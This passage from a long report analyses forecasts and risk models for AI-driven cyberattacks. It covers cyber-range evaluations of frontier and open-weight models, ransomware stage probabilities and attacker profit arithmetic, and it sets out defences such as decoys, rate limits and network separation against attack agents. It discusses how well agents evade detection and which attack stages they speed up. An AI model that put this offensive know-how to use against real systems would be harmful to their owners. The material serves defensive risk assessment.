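| Open-weight models match Astra during 2027 (Haigh, December 2026) | 55 to 75% | Open |

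Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, about three in ten of the events they give a 30% chance should happen, so only a long series of forecasts can show whether the probabilities are any good.

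These few results don't make such a series. Most of the NCSC's clear successes were also fairly safe predictions, such as more attackers getting access to AI tools. Its forecast about full automation was much more informative, but it is the only one nobody can score.

### What counts as "advanced"

No public case is clearly both fully automated and advanced, though NCSC did not define "advanced" in its May 2025 forecast. ARTEX agents came close to full automation. By autumn 2026, they were working through hundreds of objectives without further prompting, but mostly against weak passwords and badly configured systems. The attack on Zero Energy was arguably advanced, since agents used original research to take over a hardened network, but it took place in a laboratory, from a favourable starting position and with nobody defending the network.

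The forecast's deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is weeks away, or the end, which leaves another year in which the forecast could prove wrong.

The second condition in OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" model is easier to apply. It requires a model to produce new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. "Hardened" still needs interpretation, but testers can build a network, agree in advance that it qualifies and test the model against it. If NCSC had used that condition, the Zero Energy results would have nearly shown whether it was met in the laboratory, apart from the router error.

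The November ransomware forecast has similar problems. "AI-powered malware" might mean a program that consults a model while it runs, or any malware that someone wrote with a model's help. Criminals were already selling AI-written ransomware in 2025, so the second meaning is easier to satisfy. Investigators may also find no trace of AI in a victim's records. Accounts of the probability differ too. techUK summarises the forecast as "likely", which on the yardstick means 55 to 75% instead of 80 to 90%. The deadline is also unclear. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* gives a window that runs to November 2028, but "by 2028" could mean before that year begins.

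Haigh's forecast is the easiest to check, since AISI can run each new open-weight model on Zero Energy. Adding his lag of four to six months to GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating on 1 September gives January to March 2027, and adding it to GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November gives March to May. His forecast of "during 2027" therefore sensibly leaves plenty of room for delay. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind on simulated networks. Zero Energy requires both hacking skill and the ability to keep track of a long attack, and the simulated-network tests could not show which the models lacked.

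### Why forecasts were late on capability

The clearest example of progress outpacing a trend estimate comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* still said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of that length. Reaching eight hours from there requires 4.9 doublings, which would have taken until about the end of 2028 at eight months each, or until August 2027 at AISI's revised rate of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in April 2026.

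Six tasks with rough human timings aren't enough to establish that Mythos Preview's horizon was eight hours. But the timings would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of more than two years.

Such errors arise partly because a trend line gives weight to older, slower progress. A line fitted mostly to earlier models takes time to reflect the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024. Those models also arrived within a year of NCSC's first forecast, which assumed no major breakthrough. They changed what attackers could do, whether or not they count as a breakthrough in "transformative AI".

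In January 2024, NCSC also wrongly expected data to be the main barrier to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware. General-purpose models turned out to be good enough for much of this work. Even Russian state hackers have been adapting and retraining open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

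Tests can also hide progress if they set low token limits or include too few hard tasks. Long attacks can hide it too, because a model may never finish one until it gets slightly better at each step. AISI's experts misjudged how long even the Zero Energy range would hold, though they had helped build it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget. The router error may partly explain this, since AISI presumably based its prediction on the intended network.

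Forecasters won't necessarily underestimate progress next time. The three clearest misses come from two British institutions that share evidence, and all concern the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one mistake than to three independent ones. Forecasters may also overcorrect after these misses. The record justifies planning around the faster measured rates, but not assuming that progress will always exceed them.

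### Has harm also come sooner than expected?

HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* reports that "highly significant" incidents in Britain rose by 50% in the year to August 2025, the third annual increase in a row. This fits NCSC's 2024 forecast of more damaging attacks, but nobody has shown how much of the rise was due to AI. Over the next year, agents improved much faster than expected, but NCSC's more reliable figures showed no surge in harm.

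The forecasts of harm were roughly right or somewhat early, at least up to August 2026. The autumn attacks may change that, though some of the evidence for a change is poor. For example, Engadget blamed days of disruption at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on "an AI-powered hack" without explaining how anyone knew that AI was involved.

One reason for the difference is that attackers take time to adopt new tools and still struggle to turn break-ins into money. Another is that states are directly behind most of the nationally significant threats the NCSC deals with, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. A state that already has access to a power company has political reasons for choosing when to use that access, and a better agent doesn't change those reasons. A warning can also make a forecast wrong if it leads the owner to install the fix in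 time to prevent the attack.

Figures that show no surge in harm are only partly reassuring, because the footholds states acquire now cause no visible damage until someone uses them. Harm could therefore stay level for years and then rise within days during a conflict. It is also hard to know how much to discount warnings of harm, because agencies face far more criticism for missing a disaster than for predicting one that never comes, which gives them an incentive to warn early.

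### Signs that should move an estimate

In 2024 NCSC named its own sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively: more attacks, with greater complexity and impact. That is a weak indicator, because a war or a new ransomware gang could produce the same figures. More specific signs would help more:

| Sign | What it would change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy or an equally hard range | Brings forward dates for criminals and smaller states | NCSC expects it in 2027 |
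| An agent breaks into a hardened range from outside | Brings forward dates for whole attacks, not just movement inside a network | AISI plans to test this |
| An agent beats a range with skilled live defenders, or scores much higher on evasion | Brings forward dates for monitored networks | Evasion scores barely moved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| A model solves one of Irregular's "Elite" challenges | Brings forward dates for new flaws in the best-protected products | GPT-6 Astra solved none |
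| Investigators document an agent working unaided for weeks inside a well-defended organisation | Means the first HACCA may have arrived | No public case |
| The average time from fix to exploitation falls from days to hours | Shortens the time owners have to update | Individual fast cases, no reliable average |
| Serious incidents rise for several quarters under unchanged definitions | Raises estimates of harm, not of capability | British figures to August 2026 show no such rise |

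Irregular's Elite challenges are useful because they use real products and the newest models still have room to improve on them. The Last Ones is no longer a very informative test for frontier models, but it is still a good one for open-weight models.

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to decide how far a sign should move an estimate:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the sign if the forecast event is coming ÷ probability of the sign if it is not)

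Suppose an analyst gives fully automated advanced attacks a 30% chance within a year, which is odds of 3 to 7. An agent then beats a cyber range with live defenders. The analyst thinks this result is four times as likely if such attacks will arrive within a year as if they won't. The new odds are 12 to 7, or 63%, so one test result moves the estimate from "unlikely" to "likely". The factor of four is a judgement, which the analyst should ideally write down before the result comes in. Several signs from the same new model should not each count in full, since one improvement may have caused them all.

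Three results would be reasons to forecast later dates. If no open-weight model has come close to solving Zero Energy by the end of June 2027, open-weight models' lag at this level of skill is longer than the recent seven months. If two generations of frontier models make no gain on long, unsaturated attack tasks, that would suggest the trend is slowing. Continued failure to avoid detection would suggest the same, at least for monitored networks.

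Estimates also become outdated without any obvious sign. In December 2026 Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a one-year-old assessment understates the horizon by a factor of about six.

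## How can the risk be put into numbers?

The basic method is to multiply the number of attacks expected in a year by the chance that each one succeeds and by the loss from each success. Nobody has measured most of these inputs well, so the method is better for comparing risks and identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting next year's losses.

### Expected yearly loss

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

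This is the earlier formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence with units attached. The first two factors measure the threat, the third the vulnerability and the fourth the consequence. Suppose a region faces a few attacks by experts and many by agents (all the numbers are invented):

| | Expert attacks | Agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 1% |
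| Successful attacks | 3 | 50 |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $6 million | $10 million |

The agents fail 99 times in 100 and each success does a tenth of the damage, but they still cause the larger total loss.

Agents mainly raise the first two of the four factors. They sometimes raise the chance of success, and so far they have changed the loss per success least.

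Defenders have most control over the last two factors, the agents' success rate and the loss per success. If the region's companies halved both, the expected loss from agent attacks would fall from $10 million to $2.5 million. A single company can do almost nothing about the number of attackers, although police and AI developers can reduce it.

### Multiplying the stages

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every necessary stage of the attack chain:

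P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the French non-profit SaferAI, estimates these chances for a ten-person ransomware gang working without AI. The gang is attacking a small or medium-sized company and has already found a flaw in one of its public web applications.

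| Stage | Most likely chance | Most that perfecting this stage could multiply success by |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 60% | 1.7 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2.0 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 1.4 |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 1.2 |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 1.5 |
| Gathering data | 90% | 1.1 |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 1.1 |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 1.2 |
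| Locking the files | 80% | 1.3 |
| Getting paid | 30% | 3.3 |

The probabilities of the first nine stages multiply to about 6.4%, and including the probability that the victim pays lowers the figure to 1.9%. Murray and colleagues assume ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts per year. At those rates, about 128 attacks a year would succeed technically and 38 victims would pay.

The last column is 1/p. An agent that gathers data perfectly raises the gang's overall success by only 11%, because that stage rarely failed, while an agent that always gets its code to run doubles it. If a stage works only 1% of the time, an agent that solves it could multiply success by 100, so overall success can jump abruptly after a long period of little visible change.

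An agent that helps modestly at every stage can raise the chance of technical success more than one that performs a single stage perfectly. If an agent halved the chance of failure at each of the nine technical stages, the chance of technical success would rise from 6.4% to about 29%.

One easy mistake with this formula is to multiply average chances when the stages depend on each other. Suppose an attack has two stages. Half of all companies are poorly defended, and each stage succeeds 90% of the time against them. The other half are well defended, and each stage succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 50% per stage, which suggests a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably inside a poorly defended company, where the second stage is also likely to succeed.

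The other mistake is to forget that an attacker may have more than one way in. If phishing has a 20% chance of working, exploiting an unpatched flaw has a 30% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. Fixing the flaw lowers the chance to 20%, because phishing could still work.

### Google DeepMind's bottlenecks

Even when a stage of a cyberattack almost always succeeds, the work it requires can hold attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) therefore look for stages where the time, money or skill required limits attackers. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI is that it could drastically reduce these requirements.

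Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to misuse AI to arrive at seven types of attack.
2. Find the stages that cost attackers most.
3. Design tests of whether a model makes those stages cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for the change in cost.

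For the second step, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. They assumed a median Google security expert working without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

Preparing exploits and malware took 36% of the resources on average, reconnaissance took 19%, and installing the attacker's software on the victim's machines took only 3%. If AI eliminated the resources needed for preparation, an attacker could launch about 1.6 times as many attacks with the same total (1 ÷ 0.64). Doing the same for installation would allow only 3% more. To launch ten times as many attacks, an attacker would need AI to cut the resources required per attack by 90%, which would mean reductions at nearly every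 stage.

Assessors need to consider bottlenecks on both an attack's chance of success and the number of attacks. For example, SaferAI's ransomware model gives reconnaissance a success rate of 100%, so better reconnaissance can't raise the chance of success in that model, but it can still let a gang attack more companies.

The cost shares don't apply well to ordinary crime, because the 13 attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact. A gang that uses public exploits for known vulnerabilities spends much less on preparation. Rodriguez and colleagues also scored their model tests mainly by success rate, so they did not fully translate the results into changes in an attacker's costs. They found that Gemini 2.0 Flash offered no breakthrough. That model is long outdated, but the method still works with newer ones.

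### SaferAI's nine models

The SaferAI researchers tried to turn test scores into dollar figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and the companion paper with the ransomware table applies it to cyberattacks.

They built nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. At one end of the range, an amateur redirects company invoices; at the other, a top state agency steals weapons designs. For each scenario they estimated the four factors of the expected-loss formula in a world without useful AI, then asked how AI would change them.

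To connect AI skill to those factors, they used two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Experts estimated, for example, the chance that a gang would get first access using a model that can solve a particular task. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts could revise their answers after a group discussion.

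The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert in each round, which is a lot of work. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, so people estimated AI's effect in only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

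With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. They fell for espionage by top state agencies and for ransomware against large companies. Those two falls are probably an artifact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

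The estimates also depended heavily on the choice of experts. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

In their results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change in risk, but this finding probably already needs revising. It arose partly because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit the number of attempts. But the 2025 estimate of 200 attempts a year also depended heavily on how much hands-on work a gang could do, including moving through networks and finding backups, and agents have since become much better at this work.

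The test scores used in the risk models are also out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading AI models were already scoring about 93%. It instead used results from AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, and estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year to global cybercrime losses.

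About 73% of that total comes from phishing, invoice fraud and common malware. If defenders' own use of AI prevented half of this part, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. But the large share for common attacks is an assumption of the model and not evidence about crime, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for each type of attack to add up to an existing estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime. That estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would move the total to between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

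### Do cheap attempts pay?

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers. They consider a criminal who wants to maximise total profit across many victims and is limited mainly by human labour. If another attempt costs almost nothing, the criminal can tolerate failures, invented results and half-finished attacks.

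The earlier break-even calculation supports them for a single attempt, which pays if the chance of success times the net ransom exceeds the cost. But a campaign also has setup costs, and every attempt risks exposing it. Suppose each attempt has a chance d of ending the campaign, for example because a developer closes the account or a security firm publishes the attacker's addresses. The attacker can then expect to make 1/d attempts:

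Expected profit = (p × net ransom − cost per attempt) ÷ d − setup cost

If each attempt costs $50 and has a 1% chance of earning a net ransom of $20,000, the attacker makes $150 per attempt on average, before a setup cost of $10,000. If one attempt in 1,000 ends the campaign, the attacker can expect a profit of $140,000 after setup. If one in 20 does, the attacker can expect to lose $7,000, even though the cost and success rate of each attempt are unchanged. Easily detected agents are therefore a poor investment wherever defenders share warnings quickly. Detection is less of a limit for attackers who use open-weight models, because no developer can close their accounts, but victims and security firms can still recognise and block the attacks.

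A gang could probably carry out many more attacks before the work of collecting the money limited it. Murray and colleagues estimated that an average attempt takes roughly five person-days, which allows a gang about 150 attempts a year. If agents cut this to half a person-day, the gang could make about 1,500. At a technical success rate of 6.4%, it would then have some 96 victims a year to bargain with, or nearly two a week, which a ten-person gang could probably manage. At 15,000 attempts a year, it would face 18 new victims a week, and negotiation would probably become the bottleneck unless agents took over that work as well.

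The number of easy victims is also limited. Once several gangs have searched the internet for the same flaw, the remaining companies are more likely to have fixed it, so the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises.

Zhuo and colleagues' argument is stronger for break-ins than for profits. A spy group such as Vapor Panda can tolerate a low success rate because it has no ransoms to collect, but the ARTEX cryptocurrency thieves earned nothing from false reports of success. Such reports can therefore limit an attacker more than Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge.

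Attackers' profits are also a poor guide to victims' losses. In SaferAI's ransomware model, 70% of the companies whose files the gang locks never pay, yet all of them have to restore their systems.

### Shared software and extreme years

Two risks can have the same expected loss and need very different preparations. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $200,000 this year, so the expected total is $2 million. If the attacks are independent, about ten companies will lose money, and the number will rarely exceed 20. But if all the companies run the same software, and the 1% is the chance that someone exploits a flaw in it everywhere at once, 99 years in 100 pass without any loss. In the remaining year, all 1,000 companies are hit and the total is $200 million. An insurer with $5 million in reserve would almost certainly survive the first situation but eventually fail in the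 second.

The models described above account badly for links between attacks. Anterola and colleagues add up the risk from different types of attack as if they were separate, although passwords stolen in one attack often make the next one possible. They recommend replacing the sum with a diagram of how attacks lead to one another.

Rare disasters cause a similar problem even without shared software, because one case can greatly change an average. In Google DeepMind's survey, the final stage of an attack, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average. The average falls to $16,500 if one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, is excluded. Rare events affect estimates of losses in the same way. An attack as costly as NotPetya, at about $10 billion, adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss if it has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and $400 million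 if the chance is 4%. A few years without such an attack aren't enough to show which probability is right.

A loss exceedance curve is more useful than a single average because it gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed each amount. A food distributor with an expected loss of $20,000 a year needs to know whether it faces a small loss most years or a 1% chance of losing $2 million and closing. Analysts can produce the curve by simulation, but the result depends on the distribution they assume for losses. The usual choice, a log-normal distribution, understates the most extreme losses, according to *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026).

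### Attackers who change their plans

The formula treats its factors as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. Suppose half of the 5,000 agent attacks use stolen passwords and succeed 1.5% of the time, while the other half use unpatched flaws and succeed 0.5% of the time. That gives 50 successes. If a second login step cuts the first rate to 0.1%, the formula gives 15 successes, a fall of 70%. But if the attackers respond by moving all their attempts to unpatched flaws, there will be 25 successes, a fall of only 50%.

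Defenders adapt too, which SaferAI's models leave out. Crime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the data that Murray and colleagues collected, the ransomware group LockBit took an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023. By 2025, after police had disrupted the group, its partners' payouts were around $5,000. An estimate for 2025 based on the older figure would have been about ten times too high.

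### Invented precision

Many of the inputs to a figure such as $67.9 billion are guesses multiplied together. SaferAI, for example, reached its estimate of ten ransomware gangs by starting with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware services and assuming what share of them are organised groups, attack companies of the right size, both steal and lock data, and break in through software flaws. The plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, which gives a total of between 75 and 20,000 attempts a year.

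Much of the data that would help quantify the risk doesn't exist. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), the size of losses is widely modelled, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with a complete count of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, or of how many led to a data breach.

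A published count of attempts can mislead if it defines an attempt differently from the success rate it is multiplied by. The SaferAI researchers found one source that counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which seems to include every malicious email or scan. Multiplying that count by their technical success rate of 6.4% gives more than 31 million successful ransomware attacks in a year, which is absurd. The rate applies only to serious attempts against a company with a known flaw.

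### Numbers or ranks?

The main argument for numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. If modelers predict that AI will multiply losses by ten and losses stay level, they have to find the mistake. They could defend a prediction that losses will rise "significantly" after almost any result. Numbers also show where experts disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may discover, once they give figures, that one expects many small thefts and the other a single disaster.

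Regulators can also set numerical limits. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Some AI developers have tried numerical thresholds too. The AI company Magic defined its cyber threshold as a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold of doubling an attacker's productivity, but the company later dropped it.

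People can rank risks quickly and without claiming knowledge that nobody has. A small company can rank its five worst risks in an afternoon, while SaferAI's experts needed weeks or months for one scenario. But ranks can't be added or multiplied, so nobody can work out whether 50 "low" risks are worse than one "high" risk without estimating their sizes at least roughly.

Bands that each cover a factor of ten are a good compromise for most defenders. An analyst can usually defend an estimate of "between $1 million and $10 million a year", and bands that wide still distinguish a minor loss from one that would bankrupt the organisation. More detailed models are worth the effort for governments, insurers and AI developers, whose decisions affect many organisations. They are also useful for finding which stage of an attack matters most, a use that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) highlights.

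Whichever form analysts choose, they should check how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. In the first example, the agent attacks cause more harm than the expert ones if their success rate is above 0.6%. An analyst who is confident that the rate is between 0.8% and 3% can rank the agent attacks first without a more exact estimate. If the plausible range is 0.1% to 3%, the ranking is a guess, and the analyst should try to measure the success rate before refining anything else.

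## Which defences work against attack agents, and how long do they take?

Most measures that stop human intruders also stop attack agents, because agents have so far used the same methods to get in. The main difference is that agents work faster, so an owner who once had weeks to install a fix may now have days or hours. Separating a control network or replacing an old system, however, can still take years.

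On 24 November 2026, NCSC published eight points of advice against offensive frameworks, which Infosecurity Magazine lists. Organisations should:

- find out which of their systems are on the internet, and test them regularly;
- restrict those services to staff and partners where possible, and harden the rest;
- keep detailed logs, and remove anything useful to an attacker from error messages;
- fix flaws and bad configuration in whatever stays exposed;
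- put "bot challenges", which automated tools tend to fail, on important services;
- limit how many requests each account or session can make;
- slow down the creation of new accounts, and protect all accounts with strong logins;
- plant decoys where no legitimate user would go.

This advice is mostly about keeping agents out. In December, after the Zero Energy results, NCSC's Peter Haigh also advised on what to do if they get in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly, and be ready to isolate and restore compromised systems while critical services keep running.

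The lead times below are rough estimates for an organisation that has decided to act and has the money.

| Measure | Stage of the attack it breaks | Small firm | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing systems from the internet | Reconnaissance, first access | Days | Weeks to months |
| Faster fixes | First access, movement | Hours to days per fix | Days to weeks per fix; months to speed up the process |
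| Passkeys and protected administrator accounts | First access, movement | Days to weeks | Months |
| Network separation | Movement, disruption | Weeks | One to three years |
| Monitoring and response | Everything after first access | Weeks, as a bought service | Six to 18 months |
| Decoys and rate limits | Reconnaissance, first access, movement | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Tested backups | Disruption, extortion | Days to weeks | Months |
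| Replacing old systems | First access, movement | Months | Two to five years or more |

### Taking systems off the internet

Putting a service behind a company network or login gateway stops agents from attacking it directly from the internet, while staff can still use it. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that flaws in internet-facing software were the most damaging way into EU institutions for the second year in a row.

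Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that owners should have to justify every open port, plug-in and supplier connection, and should withdraw some services altogether, because agents can examine every forgotten web address and old software interface (Help Net Security, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026).

The attack on French supermarkets, whose refrigeration controllers were directly online, is good evidence for disconnecting such systems from the internet. Disconnecting one controller takes minutes, but someone has to know it is online and be responsible for it, and thousands of similar systems were still exposed weeks later.

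### Faster fixes

A fix protects a system only after developers write it, distributors package it, and owners test and install it. Developers fixed one serious Linux flaw in mid-October 2026, but at the end of the month two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their products as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Owners could protect themselves in the meantime by switching off one networking feature.

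Even a same-day fix can take a long time to reach every machine. When news of a flaw in Java leaked on 17 November, Java's developers released fixes that afternoon. But Hackaday notes that owners have to replace Java everywhere it runs, and that their usual tools for finding outdated components don't detect this flaw.

The number of fixes is also growing quickly. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for such a surge. Owners can't treat every fix as urgent. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 are on the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Hackaday recommends starting with those.

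That list is a good guide for internal systems, but a flaw appears on it only after somebody has exploited it. Attackers began exploiting the PaperCut flaws four days after disclosure, so owners should fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet without waiting for the list.

Central monitoring can shorten the delay. The British government runs a service that scans more than 6,000 public bodies and tracks each weakness until somebody fixes it. According to longform.social, the service cut the average time to fix faults in the domain name system, which directs internet traffic, from 50 days to eight. That is still much longer than the hours Haigh asked for.

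### Logins and administrator accounts

A passkey replaces the password with a secret that never leaves the user's device. The device uses the secret to answer a challenge from the genuine website, so a fake page captures nothing useful and an agent has no password to guess. This stops attacks that use leaked or default passwords, which most frameworks rely on. Passkeys would not have stopped the ConnectWise thief, who stole an application's credential, not a person's.

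Owners therefore also need to limit what each account can do. If the food distributor's administrator used a separate account, and only from a dedicated computer, an agent on an ordinary office computer would be less likely to find the password. Such measures slow an agent down but aren't enough on their own. Zero Energy had dedicated administrator machines and the agents still took control, although AISI had switched off some of the protections for stored credentials.

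A small firm that rents its email and login services can make the technical change quickly. A large organisation needs months because it has to find every old application that accepts only passwords.

### Separate networks

Network separation limits how far an intruder can go after getting in. For example, it can make it harder to get from the distributor's office computers to its refrigeration. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, which is some evidence that separation works against agents.

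Separation fails if the owner configures it badly. Even the experts who built Zero Energy misconfigured its router, so owners of ordinary networks should test their barriers as well as install them.

The work is slow because engineers first have to find out which systems need to talk to each other. A wrong guess can stop a production line. In a factory or power company, they may have to wait for a planned shutdown to make the change.

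### Monitoring and response

Agents are often easy to notice because they act in rapid bursts, and Irregular found almost no recent improvement in evasion in its tests. But somebody still has to act before the agent finishes, and Roth points out that deciding to take a production system offline can take an hour even when the alert arrives in seconds. The fastest ARTEX-assisted intrusions reached privileged accounts in under three hours, so an alert is of little use if it goes unread overnight.

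Building a monitoring team takes a long time because an organisation has to settle legal questions, export data from live systems to a new platform and hire people to watch it. Recruitment is a serious obstacle. In several British government departments, more than half of the posts in cyber security teams were vacant in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

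A small firm can buy monitoring as a service. Any firm can decide in advance who may disconnect which systems without asking permission, which costs almost nothing and could save most of Roth's hour.

### Why decoys and limits hurt agents more

A decoy is a fake file, password or computer that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with it is a strong sign of an intruder. A rate limit restricts how many requests an account or session can make in a given time.

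Rate limits most hinder attackers who rely on making many attempts. An agent trying 10,000 leaked passwords on one service at ten per second finishes in 17 minutes. If the service allows only five attempts an hour, the agent needs 83 days. A human intruder who has studied the company and tries only 20 likely passwords needs four hours under the same limit. Attackers can get around a simple limit by spreading their attempts across many accounts, so the NCSC also recommends slowing down account creation.

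Decoys exploit an agent's thoroughness. If a network contains one real administrator password and nine convincing fakes, an agent that tries them in random order has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm before it uses the real one. A careful human attacker might be suspicious of a password that was so easy to find. Help Net Security reports that NCSC Ireland expects current frameworks to interact with decoys because the frameworks prioritise speed over stealth.

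Each decoy also adds to the agent's record, which uses up tokens and makes it easier for the agent to lose track of its plan. Uninformative error messages help defenders too, because the agent plans each step from the result of the previous one. Some ARTEX agents mistook a server's response for a successful theft, and agents that make this mistake could easily mistake fake data for real data.

However, the wasted effort costs the attacker little money. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and a run at twice that price would still cost less than a few hours of a skilled intruder's time. The alarm is therefore more valuable than the delay. Decoys may also become less effective, because developers can train models to recognise them, and most of the evidence that they work against agents comes from today's agents.

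### Tested backups

A backup can stop a break-in from closing the business, but it doesn't keep an intruder out or prevent data theft. The copy has to be stored where the company's administrator accounts can't delete it, since an agent may have taken over those accounts. Staff also need to practise restoring from it. A company that has never tried may find that the copy is incomplete or takes three weeks to restore.

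A provider may also switch off its backup service during an attack, as ConnectWise did. An organisation that can't wait for the service to return needs a second backup with a different provider or on its own premises.

### Old systems

The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* explains that old systems get no fixes from their makers, have well-known flaws, and have few people with the skills to maintain them. British departments had at least 228 such systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. It estimated that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went on keeping old systems running.

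Replacing an old system takes years because other systems depend on it, often in ways nobody has written down. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI at scale against known flaws in old technology by 2028, so a three-year replacement project that starts now will finish too late. Owners need to take the system offline, or put it behind a tightly controlled gateway, while they replace it.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

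Defenders can use the same AI skills to look for flaws in their own software. Finding flaws has become cheap, but fixing them hasn't kept up:

| Programme | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scanning, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates; 6,009 confirmed of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |
| Mozilla's tests of Firefox with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 |
| Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, first three weeks | No total published | More than 2,100 |
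| First British government pilot, one month | 407 | All critical ones; no total published |
| Project Dromos, to December 2026 | 1,352 | All critical ones; total unclear |

The first row comes from Anthropic's public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, including those from Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the volunteers and companies that maintain this software, and they had fixed about 12% of them. They had fixed 421 by around the start of September, so the total was rising by about three a day. At that rate, fixing the rest would take roughly four years.

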